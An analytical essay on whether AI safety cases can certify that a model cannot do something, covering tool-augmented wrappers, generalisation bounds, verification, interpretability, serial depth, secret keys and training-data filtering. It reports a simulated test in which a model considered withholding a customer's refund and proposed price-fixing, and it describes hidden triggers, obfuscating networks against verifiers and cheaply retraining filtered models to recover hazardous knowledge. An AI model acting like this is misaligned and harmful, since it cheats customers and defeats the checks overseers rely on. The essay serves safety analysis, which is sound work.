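A small wrapper may be less able than a large one to work out which of its options would do the most damage. This advantage does not reduce accidents, and it shrinks as the tool improves. A wrapper that could never compare 1,024 routes itself can use a good planner to rank them by distance, fuel, tolls or anything else the planner measures. To act on a learned preference, the wrapper then only has to specify the measure.

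### Tools that can hold a program

A code interpreter runs any program the wrapper sends it, so the argument from size fails. A skill can be stored outside the weights, in a file, the prompt or the text the wrapper is reading, while the interpreter does the computation that the weights can't.

The wrapper might have memorised the text of a textbook route-finding program without being able to carry out the steps itself, or it might copy the program from a manual or a customer's message. It may not need a copy, because one line of code can call the shortest-path function in a widely used Python graph library. If testers switched off the company's planner but left the interpreter on, the assistant might still plan well.

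The count therefore has to include everything the wrapper can read during a task. If the wrapper can read S bits outside the weights, the system has up to 2^(B + S) possible states instead of 2^B. A context of 100,000 tokens at about 16 bits each adds 1.6 million bits. This is a thousandth of the wrapper's budget, but it could hold nearly fifty programs the size of the four-kilobyte chess engines.

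For facts, the larger count can still produce a certificate if S is small. The secret codes for 50 million parcels contain 5 billion bits, far more than the weights and the context together can hold. If the wrapper also has a gigabyte of disk space, the total rises to about 9.6 billion bits, and the certificate fails. Ordinary caching could fill the disk. If the wrapper saved each row it looked up, to avoid repeating a slow query, it would gradually copy the database.

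A parameter count never certified that a model lacks a skill, and a larger count doesn't change that, but it does undermine the weaker evidence that the skill is absent. A developer may have trained the wrapper without the planner for months and found that it never learned to plan. That result applies only to the weights, not to a planning program that arrives in a file.

Ordinary storage has this effect too. A database with a free-text notes field gives the wrapper a memory that it can write to and read later. The notes can be harmful without being a program. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores the note "API X failed", becomes less likely to try that service again, and so never discovers that the service has recovered.

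*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) measured a similar effect in arithmetic. Models received either an empty memory or a compressed one that kept an earlier wrong conclusion but not the figures behind it. With the empty memory, two models declined to answer. With the compressed one, they confidently gave a wrong value, usually the stored one, in 17% and 57% of cases. The company couldn't remove such an error by retraining or replacing the wrapper, because the next wrapper would read the same memory.

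An interpreter also makes the system harder to inspect. People can read the planner's code once and rely on that reading until someone edits it. They can read the interpreter's code too, but what it does depends on programs that are new with every call.

### What it costs to restrict the interface

All of this gives developers a good reason to restrict the connection between wrapper and tool, but each restriction removes something that made the assistant useful.

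The company could replace free queries with a fixed form. A route request might contain two depots and one of eight vehicle types, about 32 bits in total, whereas a table of road costs could hold millions. Forms also prevent malformed calls. In one of Varlamov and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the calling procedure in 33% of cases when it could write calls freely and 99% when software forced its output to fit the form. The form did not improve its choice between its own answer and the tool's.

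A form has no place for a request its designer didn't foresee, such as a route that passes a particular garage for repairs. It can also force a model to answer when it shouldn't. Some of the strongest models in *Reclaim Evaluation* declined to answer from a faulty memory when they could write freely, but entered the wrong value from that memory when they had to fill in a field with no option to decline. Every form should therefore let the model leave a field open, and somebody has to deal with the requests that come back incomplete.

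People could set the goal themselves to protect against a wrapper that reverses it, but few dispatchers can write a planner's input. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested language models as translators because they noted that formal languages shut out people without expert training. A menu with a few goals, such as cheapest, fastest or fewest tolls, is easier to use but covers fewer cases.

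People also set bad goals. Anthropic instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise profits in a simulated vending-machine business, with its bank balance as the only measure of success. The model considered keeping a customer's $3.50 refund and proposed to a competitor that they coordinate prices. Anthropic isn't certain how much the wording contributed, but it warns developers to be careful with instructions that focus on one narrow measure.

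If the planner returned one route per query, breaking ties by a readable rule, the wrapper would have nothing to choose from. But dispatchers would lose the list of alternatives they need when a driver reports a closed road. The company would also have to limit repeated queries, since a wrapper could otherwise make 1,024 slightly different requests, keep one result, and regain its 10 bits of choice. With that limit, nobody could use the assistant to compare many plans for a new depot.

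Read-only access would protect the database from deletion and keep the wrapper from leaving notes there, but staff would then have to enter every change of address customers report in the chat. The restriction would also need to cover the interpreter, saved files and the memory of earlier conversations, so customers would have to explain their problem again on each visit. Other people would still write to the database, and a delivery note typed by a customer can carry text to the wrapper as easily as a file can.

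Logging every call takes little computing, but at 10,000 calls a day and half a minute each, reading one day's log would take about 83 hours. A program can do part of the work by checking that the value in each answer matches the value the tool returned. This check would have caught the change from 492 to 491, but it would miss an accurate row about the wrong parcel, because the answer and the log would agree. Reading only a sample of the calls saves time but could easily miss errors that a wrapper makes only under rare conditions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found that having a second language model check an agent's work against the tool outputs reduced fabrication, but the second model is another network that people can't read.

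The company could go further and copy the tool's result straight into the answer, so that the wrapper couldn't misstate it. But then the wrapper couldn't correct a result even when there was good reason to doubt it, and a user in Anthropic's test would have received 492.

These restrictions work equally well on a wrapper of any size. A model with a trillion parameters that can only fill in the route form is limited to the same 32 bits per request as one with 100 million, and it would probably mistake one Newport for another less often. To catch the remaining mistakes, the assistant could show dispatchers the completed form and ask them to confirm it before the planner runs. But checking two depots and a vehicle type on every request is almost as much work as filling in the form themselves.

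## What small size adds to testing and inspection

Restrictions on the interface work on a wrapper of any size, so they give the parcel company no reason to keep its wrapper small. Testing and inspection might give it one. A model with fewer possible weight settings has less room to pass a test by memorising it, and a model with fewer weights gives people less to inspect. But the advantage in testing disappears when the tests are new, and complete inspection has so far worked only on networks far smaller than a useful wrapper.

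### The Occam bound

Suppose the company draws m route requests at random from those its dispatchers send, and trains the wrapper until it handles all of them correctly. The wrapper may have memorised them, but a standard result called the Occam bound limits how often it can fail on new requests drawn the same way.

1. Take one setting of the weights whose true error rate is above r. The chance that it gets all m random requests right is less than (1 − r)^m, which is at most exp(−rm).
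2. B bits allow at most 2^B settings, so the chance that any setting this bad gets all m right is less than 2^B × exp(−rm).
3. Choose r so that this last figure equals d, a small chance of being wrong.

Solving for r gives

error rate ≤ (B ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m

with confidence 1 − d. The bound covers every setting that makes no mistakes on the examples, so it covers whichever one training found.

The 13-parameter adapter described earlier has 208 bits. If it made no errors on 10,000 examples, its error rate would be at most about 1.5%, with 99% confidence. A 1% bound would require about 1.1 trillion examples for a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, and about 111 billion for the company's 100-million-parameter wrapper. Collecting the wrapper's examples would take 30,000 years at 10,000 requests a day.

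When a model makes errors on its training examples, as most do, a weaker version of the bound applies. It adds a margin of √((B ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2m)) to the observed error rate. For the adapter and 7,500 training problems, the margin is about 10 percentage points.

The derivation above depends only on the number of settings that training could choose from, not on how simple they are. A list of a thousand enormous programs would get the same bound as a list of a thousand tiny ones. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) therefore objects when results like this are read, as they often are, as a proof of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

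For the same reason, a frozen base model adds nothing to B. The adapter's 208 bits exclude the base model's 7.6 billion parameters, which is legitimate if those parameters were fixed before anyone drew the examples. The adapter's fixed random matrices also add nothing, although a developer who tried 1,000 sets of them and kept the best would have to add 10 bits. If the base model had trained on the same examples, all its parameters would count, and the bound would be useless.

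Choosing a prompt for a frozen model works the same way. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to specify, so 10,000 examples without an error would give a bound of 2.2%. With 200 examples, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) addresses this by deciding in advance which prompts are more plausible and assigning them fewer bits.

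### New tests make size irrelevant

If the company tests the finished wrapper on requests not used in its training, only one setting of the weights is under test, so the factor of 2^B drops out and the bound becomes ln(1/d) / m. After 10,000 tests without an error, the error rate is at most about 0.05%, with 99% confidence. This bound is about thirty times lower than the adapter's 1.5%, and it is the same for a model with 13 parameters or a trillion.

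Small size therefore helps only when the test examples were also used to develop the model, and a developer can usually avoid that by setting some examples aside. Using the set-aside examples to choose among versions weakens the bound only slightly. If the company trains 1,000 versions of the wrapper without using those examples, then keeps a version that passes all 10,000, the bound rises only to 0.12%. The formula depends on the number of versions, whatever their size. The Occam bound is more useful when examples are too scarce to set any aside, but then only a very small adapter or a short prompt has few enough bits for the bound to help.

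### Bounds for whole language models

A language model trains on billions or trillions of tokens, so researchers have tried to derive guarantees from the training text itself. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first non-trivial guarantees for pretrained language models. It restricted training to a small set of directions, which allowed heavy compression of models with nearly a billion parameters. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) pointed out that models compressed this heavily write poor text. It treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point. With so many more data points, it could use less compression and give guarantees for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters.

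*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds for models with about a billion parameters, using a much shorter way to describe a trained model. A student model proposes pieces of text, and a teacher trained on real data picks one for the student to learn from. Since the proposals come from a known random seed, a list of the teacher's picks is enough to repeat the student's whole training. Each pick takes few bits to record when student and teacher nearly agree. The list came to around one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently.

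Their bound limits how much higher a model's loss, in bits per token, can be on new text than on its training text. The table gives this maximum gap for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It omits a term for how much the loss varies between tokens, and including that term would widen every gap.

| Description of the model | Training tokens per parameter | Gap, in bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per parameter | 20 | 0.9 |
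| 4 bits per parameter | 20 | 2.9 |
| 16 bits per parameter | 20 | 10.2 |
| 16 bits per parameter | 20,000 | 0.06 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a gap of 10.2 bits leaves almost no guarantee. The last row describes a wrapper with 100 million parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its bound is tight even without compression because it has 20,000 training tokens for each parameter.

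Small models have this advantage only in some cases. When Qiu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 2 billion tokens, the bound was better for larger models, which also needed fewer bits to reach the same error. Lotfi and colleagues had also found in 2023 that larger models were more compressible. The bound depends on the length of a model's shortest known description, and the parameter count is a poor guide to that length.

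*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts concepts instead of weights, including only those the model uses from a fixed dictionary. If a model used 2,000 of 16,000 concepts, the number entered in the formula would be about 6,200, compared with 11 billion for a billion 16-bit weights. But the bound also has to include the error from replacing the model's internal states with these concepts, and an allowance for inputs that need other concepts.

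These bounds give non-trivial guarantees at realistic sizes, and they are good evidence that language models learn regularities as well as memorising text. They are much less useful to the parcel company, because they limit only the average error in predicting the next token of text like the training text. A wrapper could predict text very well and still send a lorry to the wrong Newport.

### Failures under rare conditions

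Every bound so far, including the one for new tests, limits an average over the distribution the examples came from. That average can be excellent even if the model fails every time under some rare condition. Suppose the wrapper marks low bridges as preferred for one kind of request, which accounts for one in a million requests. At 10,000 requests a day, this happens about once every 100 days. A random sample of 10,000 requests has a 1% chance of including such a case, and a 99% chance requires a sample of 4.6 million.

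If the condition is a phrase that somebody chose as a trigger, it may never occur in ordinary traffic, and then no number of random tests will reveal it. A ten-token phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only 156 bits to specify, which would leave 52 of the adapter's 208 bits to specify what to do next. The bit count therefore doesn't rule out such a trigger, though the adapter's 13 numbers may have no setting that responds to one. A wrapper with 1.6 billion bits has room for millions of trigger phrases.

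Rare failures also arise by accident, even in very small networks. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, includes one with 10 parameters that takes two numbers and outputs which is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries, so a test on 10,000 random pairs would have a 46% chance of finding no errors.

ARC found the error rate by reading the weights. The inputs fall into six regions that the network handles differently, and in four of them it is always right. In the other two, it multiplies the numbers by two factors that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so it can err when the numbers are nearly the same. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas random testing would have needed tens of thousands of samples to match its precision. Testers could also use the result to expose the fault quickly by trying nearly equal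 pairs.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does something similar for much larger networks, calculating average error from the weights with less computation than random testing. So far the method works on untrained networks with random weights. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough just to match random testing on its own trained network of 432 parameters.

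### How large a network can be formally verified

Formal verification proves that a network is safe for every input in some range, instead of testing a sample. A verifier usually starts with a region that contains all those inputs and carries it through the network layer by layer, enlarging it as needed to keep it easy to describe. If the final region contains no unsafe output, the network is safe for the whole range. An unsafe output in that region may be a false alarm caused by the enlargement, so the verifier can split the range and try again.

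The biggest obstacle is that the number of pieces can grow exponentially. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so the verifiers that scale to large networks cannot prove some true statements. Memory is another limit, because standard verifiers must fit their matrices on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread the work over several processors in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

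Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the problems on which current verifiers compete. Some of the networks are larger than the parcel company's wrapper, but the proofs sought for them cover much less:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that a proof would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
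| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of 5 flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One image, with each pixel changed by at most 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | One image, with changes to one or more pixels |

Parameter count alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The competition also includes networks with up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero, that take only two numbers as input. A proof for one of these would cover a whole square of inputs. But one set of problems turns logic puzzles into networks with 100 to 35,000 parameters, so even a small network can be as hard to verify as a puzzle is to solve. Another set uses a program that rewrites a network so that it behaves identically but is harder to verify. Someone who wanted to hide a fault could do the same without making the network larger.

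Verifiers also run out of time and make mistakes. In a trial of 60,000 problems about image classifiers, the verifier that went on to win the competition failed to finish 5% of the problems within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. For the worst classifier, it failed to finish 14%. The competition also includes a set of networks with planted faults that ordinary searches rarely find, to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe.

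Language models are harder to verify than most of these networks because their attention layers multiply quantities that both vary with the input. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (May 2026), Liu, Zhang and Zhao wrote that verification of transformers "still remains at a very early stage". They reduced false alarms on ten small models that classify the sentiment of a sentence. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified which of 50,257 tokens the full GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, would choose next.

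That is the size of a useful wrapper, but each GPT-2 certificate covers only one input and a small neighbourhood around it. The neighbourhood contains only slight changes to the numbers that represent the words, so it may not include any other real sentence. There are about 10^94 possible 20-token requests, too many for the company to certify one at a time.

It would also have to state the property to be proved. Nobody has a formula for "the query names the depot that the dispatcher meant". A rule about the output alone, such as never marking low bridges as preferred, is easy to write down, but a line of ordinary code between the wrapper and the planner could enforce it for a network of any size.

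Verifying a small part of the system is more practical. One of the competition's problem sets uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Its creators suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger systems. The proof covers a box of numbers around each sentence and its rewordings, but not the much larger language model that turns the sentences into those numbers.

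### How large a network people fully understand

Reverse engineering aims to explain how a network works, without a particular safety rule in mind. Under ARC's demanding standard, a full explanation must account for the network's accuracy using no more bits of unexplained coincidence than training put in. The largest network ARC believed it more or less understood by this standard in January 2026 had 32 parameters. It finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers.

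The network with 432 parameters does the same for ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Its designers at ARC know exactly what task it performs and worked out that some neurons track the largest number so far. But they could explain only 5 of its 16 neurons well, and the others have too many connections to separate. They can't check every region, as they did for the 10-parameter network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The company's wrapper has about 230,000 times as many parameters as this network.

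Partial understanding can still support a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proved minimum accuracies for one-layer transformers that find the largest number in a list, and found that a better explanation of the network allowed a shorter proof. The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors in each part add up.

Researchers have gone much further with a looser standard. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the Sokoban network plans, though 21 of the network's 96 internal channels remain unlabelled. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a whole language model with 67 million parameters, close to the wrapper's size, by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces. The method trains the pieces so that only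 a few matter for any given input, and removing any combination of the others, even the most damaging one, barely changes the output.

Many of the pieces had a recognisable role, and the researchers changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing a single piece. But identifying the pieces doesn't explain how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues traced only a few behaviours by hand, such as closing brackets and choosing between "his" and "her", and hope to automate the rest. Small size helps here, since *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) estimates that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle the largest language models.

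The company could save effort by looking only for the pieces that matter when dispatchers ask for routes. Both papers suggest narrowing the search this way. The result would then depend on which requests the company examined, and the search would probably miss a piece that responds only to a rare phrase.

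## Other grounds for saying a model cannot do something

A parameter count limits what a model can store. Developers can also argue that a model cannot do something because it cannot run enough steps of computation, lacks a necessary secret, or never trained on the necessary material. None of these arguments requires the model to be small, and each fails in a different way.

### Limits on unwritten reasoning

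A language model produces one token at a time, and each pass through its layers has a fixed length. To reason for longer than one pass allows, an ordinary model has to write something down and read it back, and people can read it too. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through a step that people can read.

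Their definition uses circuits whose gates handle whole numbers and fractions instead of single bits. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, pick the larger or smaller, or apply a simple function to one number. The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Without the size limit, a gigantic lookup table could make any computation look shallow.

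Finding the shallowest circuit is practically impossible, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, and the network's own code already describes one. The calculation has three steps:

1. Mark the points that people can read, normally the input and output tokens.
2. Assign a depth to every operation. Multiplying by a weight counts as 1. Adding n numbers counts as log2 n, rounded up, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.
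3. Follow every path from one readable point to the next, and take the largest total.

For a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output, the layers contribute 2, 4 and 3, so its depth is at most 9. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
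| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. A mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters has a depth of only 4,096, though for a much shorter input. Depth is therefore a separate limit that parameter count predicts poorly.

The argument from depth has the same gap as the argument from size. An upper bound on the model's depth is easy to get, but ruling out a task also requires a proof that the task needs more depth than that. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning when actions have uncertain outcomes, which no low-depth circuit can solve if some widely believed but unproven conjectures are true.

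The parcel company's planner solves an easier problem. A circuit can start with the direct cost between every two points on the map, then repeatedly join routes that meet and keep the cheapest between each two points. Each round doubles the number of roads a route can use, so 15 rounds are enough for 20,000 points. Each round needs one level for addition and 15 for comparison, so the circuit finds the cost of every cheapest route at a depth of 240. The company's wrapper couldn't simply copy this circuit, but the obstacle is size rather than depth. The circuit would take about 240 trillion gates, roughly a hundred times the operations the wrapper performs on a 10,000-token input.

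Retrieving a stored fact needs even less depth. Picking one row out of 50 million takes a chain of about 26 two-way choices, and reversing the sign of a goal takes one step, so a limit on depth gives no useful evidence about whether a model can do either. The limit matters for tasks that need a long series of dependent steps, such as making and revising an elaborate plan. Even then, it implies only that the model must write down some of the work, and the model may still be able to do the task.

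### A depth that developers can settle before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave users to decide which steps count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule for deciding. An intermediate output counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text or code.
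- Nobody has since added outputs without such a meaning.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for something else, such as another network's internal state.
- Training does not adjust the output as if it were just another layer of the network.

They call the result NLS depth. It also allows more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and permits up to 10^26 of them. They calculate that the 26 blocks of layers in Gemma 3 1B have a combined depth of at most 1,922, less than half the earlier figure for the model.

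For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d and an input of S tokens, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, a width of 768 and an input of 1,024 tokens, so its depth is about 12 × (40 + 10 + 17), or 804. The parcel wrapper is about the same size and would have a similar depth if its designers used the same layout.

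A developer can work out a model's NLS depth from the architecture, the training recipe and the planned deployment before training begins. Ordinary distillation, reinforcement learning and prompting don't change it. That makes it a convenient basis for a rule, but it also means that NLS depth misses some real changes. Deng and colleagues taught GPT-2 Small to multiply long numbers without writing the intermediate steps, but its NLS depth stayed at about 804. Reinforcement learning could also make a model's written reasoning unintelligible without raising its NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a number that developers can settle in advance, and they recommend using it alongside direct tests of whether people can follow the reasoning.

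Changes to the architecture can have a much larger effect on depth. Running all the layers k times between tokens multiplies the depth by k. If a model feeds its internal state back to its first layer instead of writing text, a thousand steps of reasoning multiply the depth by a thousand. Some recurrent designs, such as Mamba, raise it only moderately, because a shallower circuit can compute the same result in parallel. If a model has a memory that people can't read, its chain of reasoning can continue from one conversation to the next, and the architecture alone doesn't limit the depth.

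The calculated depth of a text diffusion model can depend heavily on what counts as readable. These models start with a block of random tokens and revise the whole block many times. DiffusionGemma, a Google model of this kind, also passes lists of numbers from one revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that its depth is up to 608,016 if people cannot read what passes between revisions, which is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If people can read it, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

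Engels and colleagues argue for the lower figure. They restricted the numbers to the eight most likely tokens at each position and found no drop in performance on their benchmarks. Many of those tokens were guesses at the final text. Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model and doubt that this kind of interpretation will keep working as models grow. The eight-token experiment is good evidence about the current model, but a guarantee made before training should use the higher figure.

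When a model calls a computer as a tool, Sheffield and colleagues don't count that computer as part of the AI system. The parcel wrapper's NLS depth would therefore still be about 800 even if it sent a code interpreter a program that runs for a billion steps. Inspectors could read the program, but they would have to work out what it did.

### Secrets created after training

Suppose the company finishes training its wrapper, then draws a random key of k bits and stores it in the planner, which refuses any request without the key. The weights cannot contain the key, because it did not exist when training set them. Whatever the weights are, every possible key is equally likely, so one guess is right with probability 1/2^k. With q different guesses, the probability is

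q / 2^k.

A model's size makes no difference to its chance of guessing a key. A 20-bit key has about a million possible values, so a thousand guesses would find it about one time in a thousand. With a 128-bit key, a program making a billion guesses a second for a hundred years would have about a one in 10^20 chance of success.

This is a full certificate, and it is much easier to get than one based on size because it doesn't require a large table or a lower bound on the length of a program. However, the key must be truly random, and nothing can reveal it. For example, if a program derives a 128-bit key from the second at which it ran, an attacker who knows the year has only about 32 million keys to try.

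Leaks weaken the guarantee. If s bits of information about a k-bit key leak, the average chance of guessing it in one try can rise to 1/2^(k − s). Revealing 100 bits of a 128-bit key leaves odds of about one in 268 million, which is poor protection against fast guessing. The planner itself could leak the key, for example by checking the 16 bytes one at a time and taking measurably longer after each correct byte. An attacker could then find the bytes separately, in at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, tries. The company would also lose the guarantee if a log containing the key became training data.

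The wrapper must not handle the key either. A sensible design would have a separate program attach the key after a dispatcher confirms a route request, so the wrapper could propose requests but not approve them. If that program used the key to sign requests instead of sending it, the guarantee would also depend on the signing method being hard to break, which is usually conjectured rather than proved.

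The key protects access to the planner but contains no information about roads, so a wrapper without it may still be able to plan routes in its weights, or find and run a public planning program. Encrypting the parcel database stops the wrapper from reading new rows but removes nothing it memorised earlier. Secrecy therefore doesn't show that the wrapper cannot do what the tool does. It does support the narrower claim that the wrapper cannot operate this tool, which is valuable when the tool can delete records or dispatch lorries.

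Some safeguards hide a skill that the model still has. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) trains a model to refuse hazardous questions unless a special marker comes first. The developer's software places the marker where users can't write, and the model still refuses if a user pastes the marker into a prompt. This can work while the developer controls the software, but anyone who obtained the weights could put the marker in the right place and get the hazardous answers.

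### Keeping knowledge out of the training data

The argument for secret keys also works for facts that existed before training, if nothing in the training data contains information about them. If the company kept its random parcel codes out of all training data, the weights would contain no information about the codes, however large the network was. Most knowledge is harder to exclude because it follows partly from other knowledge. A model trained on a lot of chemistry and biology can work out some medicine without training on a medical text.

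Filters can also miss short passages inside the documents they keep. Rathi and Radford (2026) recall in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 learned some basic French from short quotations in pages that were otherwise in English. They therefore filtered single tokens as well as whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

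The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model given about 1/7,000 of the training computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but its scores outside biology and medicine did not noticeably drop. The effect of filtering grew with model size, partly because small models learn less from the text even without filtering. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

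In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. The largest filtered model, with 3 billion parameters, became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The drop was large for the family of viruses that includes HIV but almost zero for the family that includes influenza. An average score would have hidden how little difference the filter made for one of the best-known human pathogens.

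Labelling mistakes can undo much of the benefit of filtering training data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When even a small share of the Spanish stories slipped through, the models' Spanish improved quickly. A stricter filter catches more but discards more harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

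### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the best-known test of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps had undone earlier safeguards added after training.

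This is a big improvement, but the attack is still cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it would take about ten hours on a modern graphics processor and cost roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues reply, in effect, that computation isn't the main expense. Building their dataset and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. That is a fair point about a lone attacker, but it doesn't apply to someone who already has the documents.

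For the protein models, restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80 at 3 billion parameters. Models with 8 million and 35 million parameters recovered by the first check, for about 13 cents or less at the same rate. It is therefore cheap both to train a small model and to restore whatever a filter kept out of it.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make recovery harder. They filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

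| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression multiplied the requirement by 20 for the largest model but only by 3 for the smallest model, which is about the size of the wrapper. Even 2 million tokens is a small amount of text, and 100,000 tokens is about one short novel. Some of the quick recovery may come from learning how research papers are written, since predicting a paper well takes more than medical knowledge.

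Other experiments needed many more tokens. When Shilov and colleagues filtered biology out of Wikipedia, a 254-million-parameter model needed 85 to 92 million tokens to catch up, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. The experiments used different texts and targets, and Glarou and Jaggi searched for the attack that needed the fewest tokens. A claim that a model resists a given amount of retraining therefore applies only to the attacks somebody tried, and a better attack may need far less retraining.

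A wrapper with tools offers an even simpler route, because a search engine would supply passages that contain the answer. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models questions together with such passages, and the models did well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but none of their defences worked against further training combined with supplied passages.

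A developer can also use this weakness for access control. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive facts in a database that only trusted users' sessions can reach. Roland and colleagues put the knowledge in removable modules of the network. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with four such modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. Removing a module left the model with about as little knowledge of that subject as a model trained on filtered data. They tested recovery with only about half a million tokens, and they expect that an attacker with more data could recover some of the ability.

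Filtering the training data would do little to stop a wrapper from learning to plan. Even if the company removed every text about route-finding, the planner's logs would still provide as many worked examples as anyone wanted.

### Inability claims in safety cases

Developers present these arguments in safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a system is safe because it couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives sample wording for the strongest form, in which the developer states that the system could not do serious harm however anyone "modified or used" it.

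That wording is very demanding. "Modified" covers further training, and "used" covers tools, memory and documents in the prompt. The grounds hold up differently under those changes:

| Ground | After further training | After adding tools or memory |
|---|---|---|
| Too few bits for a random table | Holds if the bit budget stays the same | Fails if the added storage can hold the rest |
| Limited opaque serial depth | Holds if the steps between passes stay readable | Fails if people cannot read the memory |
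| Secret key | Holds if the key stays out of the training data | Fails if a tool reveals the key |
| Filtered training data | Often fails at low cost | Fails if a tool supplies the missing text |

The first three rows are more durable than filtering, but they support only narrow claims about a table, a chain of reasoning or a lock. Filtering is the easiest to reverse, though it addresses what safety cases usually need to rule out, such as help with a biological weapon. O'Brien and colleagues note a proposal to use resistance to tampering as evidence. If many different attempts to restore a capability fail, the model probably lacks the internal mechanisms for it. This is reasonable evidence for a company that keeps its weights secure, because an attacker who can only send prompts has fewer options than the testers had. For weights that anyone can download, the tests would have to anticipate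 every future attack.

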